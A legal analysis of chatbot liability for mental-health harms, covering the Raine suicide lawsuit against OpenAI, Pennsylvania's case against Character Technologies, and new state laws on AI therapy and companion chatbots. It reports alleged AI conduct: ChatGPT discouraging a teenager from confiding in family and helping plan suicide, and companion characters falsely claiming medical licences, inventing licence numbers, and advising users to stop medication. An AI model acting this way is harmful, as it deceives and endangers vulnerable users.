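Two other suits against OpenAI concern deaths after advice about drugs. Sam Nelson's parents sued in May 2026 over his fatal overdose. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss illegal drug use, but that a later model gave him personalised advice and so practised medicine without a licence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication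 that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

An OpenAI spokesman responded to the Nelson suit by saying that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" and that the version Nelson used was no longer available, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*. The company may go further in court. When an insurer accused it of providing unauthorised legal advice, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, as The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports. The Raines' complaint is worded to avoid the equivalent argument about therapy, since it accuses OpenAI itself of practising psychology through ChatGPT.

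### Whether the chatbot made a difference

California courts decide causation by asking whether the company's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. Conduct normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

In a psychiatric injury case, experts usually have to show that conversations with a chatbot can cause or worsen the condition, and that the conversations probably did so in the injured person. The lawyers who petitioned for coordination assert that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users. But much of the published evidence consists of individual cases, in which it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges can exclude speculative expert opinions, so some plaintiffs could lose before a jury hears their case.

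Usage figures do not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to a suicide. The Raines quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die, which he reached by multiplying the world's weekly suicides by the rough share of people who use ChatGPT. The estimate suggests that OpenAI knew people at risk were using its product, but it does not show whether ChatGPT made their deaths more or less likely. The Raines also allege that their son Adam's daily use rose from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. Heavier use may have made him worse, or he may have used ChatGPT more because he was getting worse. The content of the chats is probably better evidence of ChatGPT's effect on him than the hours he spent using it.

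A recent verdict suggests that jurors can accept this kind of causation. Redmond reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman with depression and anxiety after finding Meta and Google liable for the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. Both companies reportedly plan to appeal. Other states may require more than psychological harm. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court in New York dismissed claims over an online platform's addictive design because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. Chesterton might have struggled to bring a claim there, while Winters would at least have met the injury requirement.

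In their failure-to-warn claim, the Raines allege, much as Garcia did, that an adequate warning would have let them monitor or stop their son's use of the chatbot. This lets them avoid arguing that a teenager in crisis would have followed a notice on his screen, but they face the question of how the warning would have reached a parent, which Goldman raised about *Garcia*.

### Earlier illness

A company cannot avoid liability just because the injured person was unusually fragile. If a chatbot makes an existing illness worse, the company can be responsible for the added harm, but not for the original illness. The claim fails if the user would have suffered the same harm at the same time without the chatbot.

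In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI points to his earlier risk factors and to ChatGPT's replies urging him to get help. His parents do not deny that he had earlier difficulties, and their complaint reproduces a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides therefore dispute whether months of conversation with ChatGPT made his death more likely. The parents cite replies that allegedly discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him prepare for suicide.

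An earlier diagnosis can also help the plaintiff prove duty and breach. OpenAI can argue that Lines's bipolar disorder caused his manic episode, but because he told ChatGPT about the disorder, the company will have a harder time arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger of agreeing with his delusions.

### Suicide as an intervening act

In suicide cases, a company can also argue that the user's own decision broke the causal chain. California's approach comes largely from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a state appeal court distinguished careless defendants from those who intend to cause serious mental distress. A careless defendant is liable if their conduct left the person unable to control a suicidal impulse. If the person understood the act and could have resisted, the suicide counts as an independent cause. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable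 in either situation.

The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. That is not the same as intending to distress them, so a court might apply the rule for careless defendants. OpenAI could then argue that a user who planned for a long time was still in control. The family would probably need psychiatric evidence about Adam's state of mind.

However, plaintiffs can also rely on the rule that an intervening act generally does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If a company should design its chatbot not to encourage suicide, it can hardly defend failing to do so by pointing out that the user died by suicide.

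*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) shows how an interactive product may differ from older media. The parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. A California appeal court rejected their claims, partly because Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them to act in real time. ChatGPT, by contrast, replies to one person about their situation while they are deciding what to do.

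### Whether crisis referrals help the company

OpenAI's 100 referrals are its best evidence that it took some care, and they also support an argument that a better warning would not have helped. Evidence that the pastors in *Nally* had encouraged medical care similarly helped their defense.

The Raines allege that the referrals gave users and parents a false impression that the safeguards were working, because ChatGPT mentioned crisis resources and then carried on with the same conversation. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, without ending a conversation or alerting his parents. If that is true, the referrals may be evidence that the software detected the danger, which would make it harder to excuse continuing the conversations.

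Both accounts could be accurate. The parents allege that Adam sent more than 300 messages on one day near the end of his life, so 100 referrals over several months could be a small part of what he read. The total also does not show whether ChatGPT gave the referrals when the danger was greatest, or whether its next reply supported them by encouraging him to talk to family or undermined them by helping with a plan.

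A referral, like Replika's instruction to call emergency services, is not a warning about the product. In September 2025, a group of clinicians published an open letter proposing a fuller message for users who express suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line. The Raines cite this proposal with approval, although part of it resembles the notices companies already use. Unlike those notices, it would appear during the crisis and tell the user what to do next. Because the clinicians wrote after Adam's death, their letter cannot show what OpenAI knew beforehand, but it could help show that a clearer response was practical.

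In the sample case, the company would have a fairly strong defence if the app had responded to the crisis with such a message and then kept encouraging the user to contact someone. If the app had shown the message but then agreed that the user's situation was hopeless, a jury could reasonably give the message little weight.

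## Is a chatbot that acts as a therapist practising without a licence?

State licensing laws restrict who may treat patients and who may claim to be a doctor or psychologist. A state can generally enforce these laws before anyone gets hurt. Because the laws protect the public, an individual user cannot waive them. Terms of use therefore cannot give a chatbot company permission to practise medicine, just as a patient's signed consent form does not make it legal for an unlicensed surgeon to operate.

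### Reserved acts and reserved titles

Some licensing rules forbid unlicensed people to do certain work, such as diagnosing illness, whatever they call themselves. Others forbid them only to use a professional title or claim a licence. The California section that Adam Raine's parents cite allows only licensed people to provide a wide range of psychological help. British law on psychology mainly restricts titles. Only a registered professional may use the title "clinical psychologist", but anyone may call themselves a psychotherapist or counsellor.

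A notice that an app is not a therapist helps a company comply with a law that restricts the use of professional titles, provided the chatbot does not contradict the notice. The notice helps much less with a law that restricts who may perform certain acts, because an app that assesses a user's depression and recommends treatment could break that law without using a professional title.

However, a law on acts, read literally, could cover a great deal of ordinary conversation. A friend who talks someone out of a bad habit is using psychological methods of a sort. Courts need to distinguish comfort from treatment, and they might sensibly ask whether the chatbot's replies assess one person's condition and recommend something specific for it. The guided exercises for low mood in the sample case would be borderline under that test.

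Legislatures sometimes decide that a disclaimer is enough. In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), a federal judge in Texas found that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for drafting wills and other legal documents, amounted to practising law without a licence. The program had told users it could not advise on their exact situation. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban on the program.

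California similarly lets alternative healers treat people without a medical licence if they disclose in writing that they are not licensed physicians and the client signs an acknowledgement. But a healer loses this exemption by telling a client to stop taking prescribed medication, as two characters did in the consumer groups' test of Character.AI. In both states a statute gives the disclaimer its effect, and most licensing laws contain no such provision.

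### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine asked the state's Commonwealth Court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine without a licence. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration described the case as the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a US governor. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) had already complained to attorneys general and mental health licensing boards in all 50 states about therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio.

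The case came out of a 12-employee task force at Pennsylvania's Department of State, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026), a report for the news organisation Spotlight PA. The department also set up a hotline and complaint system for "Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot", which had received 18 complaints by May.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a single conversation. An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie" from the many results. Its profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

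The investigator told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. According to the petition, it mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave a licence number, which the Board alleges is invalid.

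The Board relies on Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act. Under section 422.10, nobody except a medical doctor may:

1. practise medicine and surgery;
2. purport to practise medicine and surgery;
3. use a title, such as "physician" or "doctor of medicine", to hold themselves forth as authorised to practise; or
4. hold themselves forth as authorised to practise in any other way.

Section 422.38 allows the Board to seek an injunction without showing that the conduct injured anyone. If the court finds a violation, it must order the offender to stop until they obtain a licence. A software company cannot qualify as a doctor, so an order against Character Technologies would in effect be permanent.

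### The fiction defence

A Character.AI spokesperson declined to discuss the lawsuit with White but pointed to disclaimers telling users that characters are not real and "should be treated as fiction". According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies contends that its characters are fictional and intended for role play, and that prominent disclaimers accompany every chat. The company argues that someone who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. Dechert adds that a user, not the company, created Emilie.

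This is a serious defence. An actor in a hospital drama uses the title "doctor" and diagnoses other characters without practising medicine. Many people who talked to Emilie may have understood that they were taking part in a story, especially because the profile cast them as the patient.

The argument about reliance fits a claim by an injured user better than it fits this case, because section 422.10 does not mention reliance and section 422.38 does not require an injury. The notices could still influence how a court reads "hold forth", because a company does not obviously hold anyone forth as a doctor if the whole audience can see that the doctor is invented.

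The Board's evidence that the chatbot violated the first prohibition, on practising medicine, is rather thin. The Shapiro Administration publicised a remark that the chatbot was "dispensing medical advice" within minutes, but the conversation in the petition contains only an offer of an assessment, with no diagnosis or prescription. If a character did diagnose a user and recommend a drug, the fiction defence would be weak because the user's symptoms and the drug's effects would be real.

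The ban on *purporting* to practise applies to people who only pretend to treat patients, so proving that Emilie was not a doctor would not help the company. The company would have to show that the pretence was obvious.

The defence is strongest against the rule on titles. Emilie's profile called it a "Doctor of psychiatry", but a rule that banned every such label would also ban novels and plays about doctors. A court would probably consider the title in context, including the site's notices and other characters.

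The chatbot's claim to hold a Pennsylvania licence is the hardest to excuse as fiction. The investigator asked a factual question about his own state, and the chatbot said yes and gave a licence number. The company can say the chatbot was answering in character as part of a role play, but a user who sincerely wanted to know whether it was licensed would ask much the same question.

The petition does not mention any notices, so the court will need evidence of what the investigator saw. In the consumer groups' test, the only notice that mentioned licences disappeared once the user started typing. If that happened here, nothing left on the screen specifically denied that Emilie held a licence.

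The company could also point out that the investigator was pretending too and never believed he had found a psychiatrist. That would defeat a claim for damages, but Pennsylvania can seek an injunction even if there is no victim. Regulators commonly use undercover tests so that they don't have to wait for a patient to be harmed.

### Other companion sites make the same claims

Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's experiment on other sites a month later. As White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, a reporter identified ten popular companion and role-play chatbots, chose or created doctor characters, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did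 not claim to be licensed.

Behaviour varied across the five sites. "Dr. Jenna" was already available on Talkie, with more than 1,300 followers. It suggested that the symptoms might come from depression, claimed to have practised for five years and gave its licence number as "12345". Replika's chatbot at first said it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It supplied a false licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

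That difference matters for a law against holding out. Someone who tells a chatbot to play a doctor knows where the claim came from, so it is hard to say that the company deceived them. A stranger who finds Dr. Jenna in a list of characters does not know who wrote the character or why. The second situation is closer to the Pennsylvania case. Replika's initial refusal, however, shows that its software could answer the question properly, and one instruction was enough to change the answer.

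Replika told Spotlight PA that it had never presented itself as a medical triage service, and that it had "taken measures" in response to concerns raised by the Pennsylvania lawsuit. Kindroid cited its terms of service, which state that its products are for entertainment and do not offer medical advice. It said that a character set up as a physician produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role" when a user asks for a licence number, and that the model cannot check the medical board's register.

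Kindroid's explanation is probably accurate, but it does not help much under the Pennsylvania law, because a human impostor who makes up a licence number has not consulted the register either. The replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that a company can prevent at least some of these claims. Like the earlier tests, this one does not show how often ordinary users receive them.

### Who is practising?

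Since a chatbot is not a legal person, only the company or the user who created Emilie could have broken the licensing law.

The Board mainly argues that Character Technologies practises medicine "by allowing" a character to talk with the public while claiming to be a doctor. Pennsylvania's rules for interpreting statutes define "person" to include a corporation, so the Act can apply to a company. But section 422.10 does not expressly forbid allowing someone else to practise. Applied broadly, the Board's argument might also make an online forum responsible for any member who posed as a doctor.

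The petition's narrower claim, that the company practised "through the use of its artificial intelligence system", is more convincing because Character.AI's model composes each reply, whereas a forum displays what its members write. The person who created Emilie may have written little more than a profile and some instructions, and the petition does not allege that they told it to claim a Pennsylvania licence. If the model invented the licence number, as Kindroid says its own model does, no user wrote it.

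A creator could still be responsible in some cases. Someone who gave a character a false licence number and offered that character to strangers as a source of treatment would have a poor claim to be writing fiction, much weaker than that of someone who wrote an ordinary role play about a psychiatrist.

Courts have previously treated the owner of software as the practitioner. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a website's owner had practised law without a licence because the site's software selected legal exemptions and filled in customers' bankruptcy forms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal similarly treated a chatbot's statements as the airline's own. But both businesses offered their software as help with a real problem, while Character Technologies says it offers stories. These cases would be more comparable to an app that advertises support for depression.

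The company might argue instead that nobody was practising, because the legislature wrote the Act for human doctors. But accepting that argument would let a company use software to provide a service that it could not legally provide by hiring an unlicensed person. A judge might still prefer to leave the problem to legislatures, several of which have now written statutes specifically on AI therapy.

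Even if the Board won completely, many AI companions would be unaffected. Psychiatrists are medical doctors, but Pennsylvania licenses psychologists, counsellors and social workers under other statutes. A character that claimed to be a licensed therapist would therefore raise the same questions under a different law, with its own list of forbidden acts and titles.

### Where the case stands

The Commonwealth Court does not appear to have ruled on the Board's request by early December 2026. The petition is for a cease-and-desist order, and the state said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

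Character Technologies' bankruptcy does not necessarily halt the case, because federal law lets a state continue an action to enforce its regulatory powers unless it is trying to collect a money judgment. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court about the company's safety and privacy practices, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice mentions the Pennsylvania case. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states want any buyer to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed.

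The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. Disney won certain other assets and a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a Delaware court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

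Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. An order on those terms can protect a buyer from many of the seller's past liabilities, but the buyer must still obey licensing law. If characters kept claiming to hold medical licences after the sale, the Board could sue the new owner over those conversations. An injunction that bound only Character Technologies might achieve little, because the company would no longer run the app.

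### Does practising without a licence prove negligence?

An injunction would not compensate anyone, so a user who wanted damages might try to use the same breach of licensing law to prove negligence. This is the doctrine of *negligence per se*, in which a statute sets the standard of careful conduct and the plaintiff does not have to prove what a reasonable company would have done. The plaintiff normally has to show that the statute was meant to protect people like them from the kind of harm they suffered, and that the breach caused that harm.

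*Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a New York case about a buggy driven at night without legally required lights, is a standard example. Judge Cardozo wrote that an unexcused failure to use the lights was negligence in itself, but that it mattered only if it had contributed to the collision. In California, by contrast, breaking such a law only creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut, and some states treat it only as evidence for the jury to weigh. Pennsylvania courts also ask whether the statute protects a particular group and not just the general public, which could be an obstacle to a claim based on medical licensing.

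The doctrine that breaking a safety law can prove negligence is a poor fit for licensing laws. A buggy without lights is more dangerous on any dark road because it is harder to see, but a driver without a licence may drive perfectly well. Courts have often refused to treat a missing licence as proof of careless driving.

New York's highest court reasoned this way in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), the case of the patient who became paralysed after nine treatments by a chiropractor without a medical licence. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer negligence from the chiropractor's breach of the licensing law, and the jury found for the patient. Judge Lehman, writing for the majority, ordered a new trial. He accepted that the law existed to protect the public from unskilled practitioners. But he concluded that if the chiropractor had treated her with proper skill, the missing licence did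 not cause her injury, because a licence would not have prevented it. Judge Crane dissented and would have let the jury consider the violation as some evidence of negligence.

The New York legislature sided with Crane. Since 1971, section 4504(d) of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules has made unlicensed practice of medicine *prima facie* evidence of negligence in a case of injury or death. A jury may find negligence on that basis, but the defendant can offer evidence of proper care. The patient must still prove that the treatment was a cause of the injury. Because the section covers only medicine, it might help a user diagnosed and treated by a "psychiatrist" character, but probably not one whose chatbot acted as a counsellor, since New York licenses counsellors under a separate law.

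Where *Brown* is still good law, licensing law adds little to a claim over a chatbot, because a plaintiff who can prove that its replies were unskilful can usually prove ordinary negligence too.

A false claim to hold a licence can be more directly connected to the injury than the lack of a licence. In *Brown*, the absence of a certificate did not itself change how the patient's body responded to the treatment, but a chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychiatrist may change what a user does. Someone who stops taking medication because they believe a psychiatrist has approved the decision can argue that they would have ignored the same advice from a fictional character. That argument would not be available to a user who would have stopped anyway.

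Part of the reasoning in *Brown* also favours injured users. Lehman explained that the chiropractor had held himself out as qualified by offering treatment, so he had to meet the standards of people who offered it lawfully, even though he had no licence. In the variant of the sample case where the chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, the user could cite this reasoning and the *Nally* footnote to argue for a professional standard of care. The comparison is weaker if the chatbot makes no such claim, because the chiropractor had presented himself as qualified.

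## What do the new state laws on AI therapy say, and does a disclaimer satisfy them?

Pennsylvania is relying on a licensing statute written for human doctors. Since 2025, other states have passed laws on AI therapy itself. Some reserve therapy for licensed people, some restrict what a company may claim about its chatbot, and Utah permits mental health chatbots on certain conditions. Other laws require AI companions to display notices and respond to suicidal statements. As with the older licensing laws, a disclaimer helps a developer more under a law that restricts claims than under one that restricts what the chatbot does.

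Published lists of these laws differ because they group the laws differently. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, names Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. An April 2026 map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* includes Idaho and Utah, though Utah's law is not a ban. Of Ruder's seven states, only Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont forbid companies to offer therapy unless a professional provides it. Tennessee restricts only claims, as do Colorado's rules for companies. An earlier version of Colorado's bill banned offering psychotherapy without a professional, according to BillTrack50 (2026), but the final Act does not.

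### Illinois and the companion that never mentions therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, does not let anyone "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy through internet-based AI. After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

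A company cannot comply simply by hiring a therapist to supervise its chatbot. The Act lets licensed professionals use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions.

The ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a company can break the law even if it calls its app something else. It is less clear whether the Act covers a companion whose maker never mentions therapy. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Read literally, "improve" could cover any app meant to cheer people up.

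A company could answer that "provided to" refers to the purpose of the service, and that its service is for companionship or entertainment. The Act's stated aim of safeguarding people seeking therapy supports that narrower reading. The Act's definition of "therapeutic communication" includes emotional support, reassurance and empathy, which companions offer constantly, but it applies only in "a clinical or professional setting". The Act uses the term in its rules for licensed professionals, not in the general ban.

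A companion with no mental health features is therefore probably outside the Act, even if some of its users treat it as a therapist. The app in the sample case is more exposed, because its maker designed exercises to relieve low mood. It would have to argue for one of three exemptions:

- **Peer support** comes from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or recovery from substance use. A chatbot has no such experience, even if it plays a character who has recovered from depression.
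- **Religious counselling** comes from clergy or other religious leaders acting within their duties, so a chatbot that plays a pastor would not qualify.
- **Self-help materials** and educational resources are exempt if they are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy".

A disclaimer matters mainly under the self-help exemption. The notice in the sample case is evidence that the app does not purport to offer therapy, but the company would also have to show that a chatbot counts as "materials". Unlike a workbook, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot composes replies about one person's problems. The guided exercises might qualify if they are scripted, but six weeks of nightly conversation about depression is much less like a workbook. In the variant where the chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, the exemption would probably not apply, because the product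 would be purporting to offer therapy despite the notice.

The Act also requires licensed professionals to get a client's specific written agreement before using AI on a recorded session, and accepting general terms of use does not count. This rule does not apply to companion apps, but the Act gives users no way to consent to therapy from an unlicensed company.

### How the other bans differ

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies most of the Illinois ban but omits the word "improve". It covers services "to diagnose or treat", so exercises for low mood are easier to defend there than in Illinois. It also exempts approved research and FDA-cleared AI tools.

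Enforcement of Rhode Island's ban is uncertain. The state's health and human services office can investigate any violation and make rules, but the Act specifies penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. In *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), the law firm Nixon Peabody nevertheless reads the Act as preventing companies from offering companions as therapy without a licensed professional.

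Vermont's ban may be narrower than it looks. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines mental health services as those that address someone's mental health "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision is the final clinical determination about a diagnosis or about starting, changing or ending treatment. If a court reads "and" as requiring both, the ban would not cover a chatbot that only comforts people. A chatbot that told a user to stop their medication, as two characters did in the consumer groups' test of Character.AI, would be closer to making a therapeutic decision. Its maker could still argue that only a clinician can make a "final clinical determination".

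Vermont gives users more power to enforce its law than Illinois or Rhode Island does. A company that breaks Vermont's ban also violates the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets the attorney general and private parties sue.

Maine's governor signed a similar ban on 13 April 2026 (Maine Legislature, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The ban makes it an unfair trade practice to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Maine's consumer law generally lets buyers sue if they have lost money or property, which might exclude people with free accounts. A fiscal note for the Maine Legislature predicted only a "minimal number" of new court cases.

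### Laws about what a company claims

Under Tennessee's law, no one who develops or deploys an AI system may "advertise or represent to the public" that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. According to LexBlog (2026), the law took effect on 1 July 2026 and includes a *private right of action*, so both officials and injured people can sue.

A clear notice that an app is not a therapist is useful evidence under this law if the company's advertising is consistent with it. The outcome is less clear when the chatbot itself claims to have a licence. The company could argue that a reply in a private chat is not a representation "to the public", and that it never approved the claim. A user could respond that the company offers the same chatbot to everyone.

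The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) addresses that problem more directly by barring a company from stating or implying that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or that any feature or avatar is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. The company also may not "knowingly cause or program" the system to make such claims. It could therefore defend itself by showing that it did not know its chatbot made them, but that defence weakens once journalists or users have reported the claims. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation.

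Nevada also forbids companies from offering a system that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. A disclaimer does not satisfy this rule, so a developer could not offer a treatment chatbot in Nevada even if every message labeled it accurately. The law's self-help exception does not clearly help either, because it protects advertisements and statements about self-help products, not how the products are programmed.

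The makers of general assistants can argue that they did not program their products specifically for mental health care. Safety work complicates that argument a little. For example, OpenAI had clinicians help write and assess ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and a regulator could describe this as programming it to provide care. But teaching a chatbot to recognise a crisis and recommend professional help is probably different from programming it to treat the user. A court that treated the two as the same would discourage companies from making their products safer.

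Colorado's rule on claims expressly covers what the chatbot tells the user. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* prohibits using any term in an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs" that implies its output comes from a licensed psychotherapy provider or is equivalent to such a provider's services. The Act also bars claims that would lead a reasonable user to expect the confidentiality of therapy, such as the characters' promises of confidentiality in the consumer groups' test.

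Colorado is also the clearest example of a state that gives a disclaimer legal effect. Its rule exempts self-help, coaching, journaling and other wellness tools if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and they disclose clearly and conspicuously that they are "not a substitute for clinical care".

The words "not a therapist" may not meet the second condition, because they don't tell users that the app cannot replace treatment. Even a disclaimer that met this condition would not exempt an app that treats depression. The exemption also seems too broad because, taken literally, it removes a qualifying wellness app from the whole section, including the rule against false promises of confidentiality. General consumer law would still prohibit such a promise if it was deceptive.

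California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, covers implied credentials across health care. It bars terms in an AI system's advertising or functionality that imply a licensed *natural person* is providing the care or advice. Under this law, telling users that they are talking to software therefore helps the company more than telling them that the software is not a therapist. A chatbot presented as an AI that is as good as a psychologist would be easier to challenge in Colorado than in California, because Colorado's law also covers claims of equivalence.

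Other states have written narrower rules. Nebraska forbids conversational AI services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Delaware forbids any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

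### Utah's conditions for mental health chatbots

Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), also known as HB 452, covers generative AI chatbots whose conversations resemble the confidential ones people have with a licensed therapist. It applies only if the supplier also represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition.

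The company's description is therefore not decisive. A user of the sample app could accept that it is not a therapist and still reasonably believe that its exercises will help them manage depression, which is enough to meet the second test. Chatbots that provide only scripted output, such as guided meditations, are exempt, but this exemption does not cover the sample app because it also holds open-ended conversations.

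Utah requires a covered chatbot to disclose that it is AI and not human before the user can access it, again after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The user in the sample case opens the app every night, so they might see the notice only once. Utah does not require the chatbot to disclose that it isn't a therapist, and the required disclosure would not contradict a chatbot's claim to be an AI with a therapist's licence.

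The other conditions may protect users more. The law bars suppliers from selling users' health information or messages, and from using those messages to target advertisements for other products. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. If the division goes to court, a judge can order the supplier to give up money it received unlawfully and direct that money to injured consumers.

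HB 452 also offers suppliers a defence if someone accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law. The supplier must have filed a written safety policy with the division and followed it. Among other things, the policy must describe how the supplier:

1. involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
2. tests it before release, and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional;
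3. responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm; and
4. puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit.

This requires far more than a disclaimer. The comparison with human therapy may also be hard to prove, since even the Therabot trial did not test it.

### Companion laws that require notices

The companion laws apply whether or not a product offers therapy. By June 2026, eleven states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026.

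New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from operators that don't comply.

Rhode Island has adopted a law with a similar definition, reminder interval and penalty, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Nixon Peabody, operators' crisis protocols must also cover threats to harm other people, and operators must report to the attorney general how often users trigger them.

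In California, an operator must disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the other main duties as crisis protocols and special protections for minors, such as break reminders and a block on sexual content. Operators must send the reminders every three hours, but only to users they know are minors. An adult who clearly understands that the companion is software may see no required notice saying so.

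Most of the notices these laws require therefore state the chatbot's status and don't warn that its safety advice can weaken in a long conversation. They are also poorly timed for that danger, since one character's advice in the Character.AI test had deteriorated within 100 messages, a point a user could easily reach in under three hours.

The crisis protocols are more useful because they require a response when the user is in danger, but a referral may achieve little if the companion continues the harmful conversation.

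### How the laws compare

| Law | Trigger | Penalty or remedy | Main enforcer | Can users sue under it? | Effect of "not a therapist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois** | Providing or offering therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation | Professional regulation department | No express right | Supports the self-help exemption |
| **Maine** | Providing or offering therapy | Consumer-law remedies | Attorney general | Yes, if they lost money or property | Little |
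| **Rhode Island (therapy)** | Offering diagnosis or treatment | None specified for the ban | Health and human services office | No express right | Supports the self-help exemption |
| **Vermont** | Offering mental health services | Consumer-law remedies | Attorney general | Yes | Little |
| **Nevada** | Claims about care, or programming for it | Up to $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | No express right | Helps with claims, not programming |
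| **Tennessee** | Presenting AI as a mental health professional | Consumer-law remedies | Attorney general | Yes | Helps if advertising agrees |
| **Colorado (therapy)** | Implying licensed care or therapy-like privacy | Consumer-law remedies | Attorney general | Unclear | Fuller wording can exempt a wellness tool |
| **Utah** | Offering a mental health chatbot | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection | No express right | Some evidence that the law does not apply |
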